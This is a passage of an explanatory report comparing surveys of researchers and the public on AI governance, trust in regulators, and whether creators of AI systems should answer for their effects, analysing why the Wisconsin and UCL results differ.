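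Most researchers also accepted some limits on their own work. Fifty-nine percent agreed that research institutions should discuss the ethical implications of potentially harmful work before publishing it. While 84% said researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% said they must always share the trained model.

More recent evidence on whom to trust comes from the public. In a British survey reported by the Alan Turing Institute (2023), 41% chose an independent regulator to make sure that AI is used safely, more than chose any other option. In 2024/25, the share was 58%, according to the research organization NatCen. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study covering several countries, found that citizens tended to prefer public governance to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones.

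### Who should answer for AI's effects

The Wisconsin and UCL findings seem to conflict on responsibility. On average, Wisconsin respondents leaned slightly against the view that scientists are responsible for how others use their discoveries (2.79 out of 5), while two-thirds of UCL respondents would hold the creators of AI systems responsible for the systems' effects.

Comparing an average with a percentage can't explain a gap this large. If two-thirds of a sample agree with a statement on a five-point scale, the average can't be below 3.0, even if everyone else strongly disagrees. In practice it would be well above 3.0.

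Wording is the most likely explanation. The Wisconsin statement was about discoveries rather than finished systems, and it described harm that came about through "other people", while the UCL statement did not mention users. The UCL phrase "held responsible" also suggests something that a court or regulator does, whereas Wisconsin's "are responsible" could refer to a moral burden. Respondents may also have had different people in mind. A question just before the Wisconsin statement described scientists as "people like you", but a professor who read the UCL statement could easily have thought of a large company.

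Other Wisconsin answers support this explanation. Respondents tended to agree that a discovery is neither good nor bad in itself and that only its use matters (3.67), but they agreed more strongly that the authorities should require scientists to respect ethical standards (4.19). They accepted duties for their own conduct but were reluctant to take responsibility for what others did later. O'Donovan and colleagues saw some evidence of a similar "division of moral labour" in their survey, with scientists responsible for research and society for its uses.

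The surveys' different dates could also matter. Between the two, a few well-known companies began selling chatbots to millions of people, which made it easier to think of a creator who should be held responsible for the results. Neither team has published a repeat of its question, so nobody can tell how much opinion changed.

The samples also differed: unlike the Wisconsin respondents, most UCL respondents worked outside the United States, and three-quarters said their jobs mostly involved AI. Countries differ in how readily they hold manufacturers liable, which may affect what respondents consider fair. A greater share of pessimists in the UCL sample is less likely to explain the difference in results. Even the Wisconsin skeptics averaged only 3.01 on responsibility, so a sample made up entirely of them would still have averaged close to neutral.

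Together, the two results give legislators more support for holding companies liable for their products than for holding academics liable for their papers. But they don't settle the hardest cases. Suppose a criminal uses an AI program to imitate a woman's voice and persuades her father to send him money. The criminal is plainly to blame, but the father may never find him, and the company that made the program has money to pay compensation. Two-thirds of the UCL researchers might want the company to pay, or they might have been thinking only of harm from faulty products. A more useful survey question would describe a case like this and ask who should pay, and whether the answer changes if the company had known criminals were using its program.
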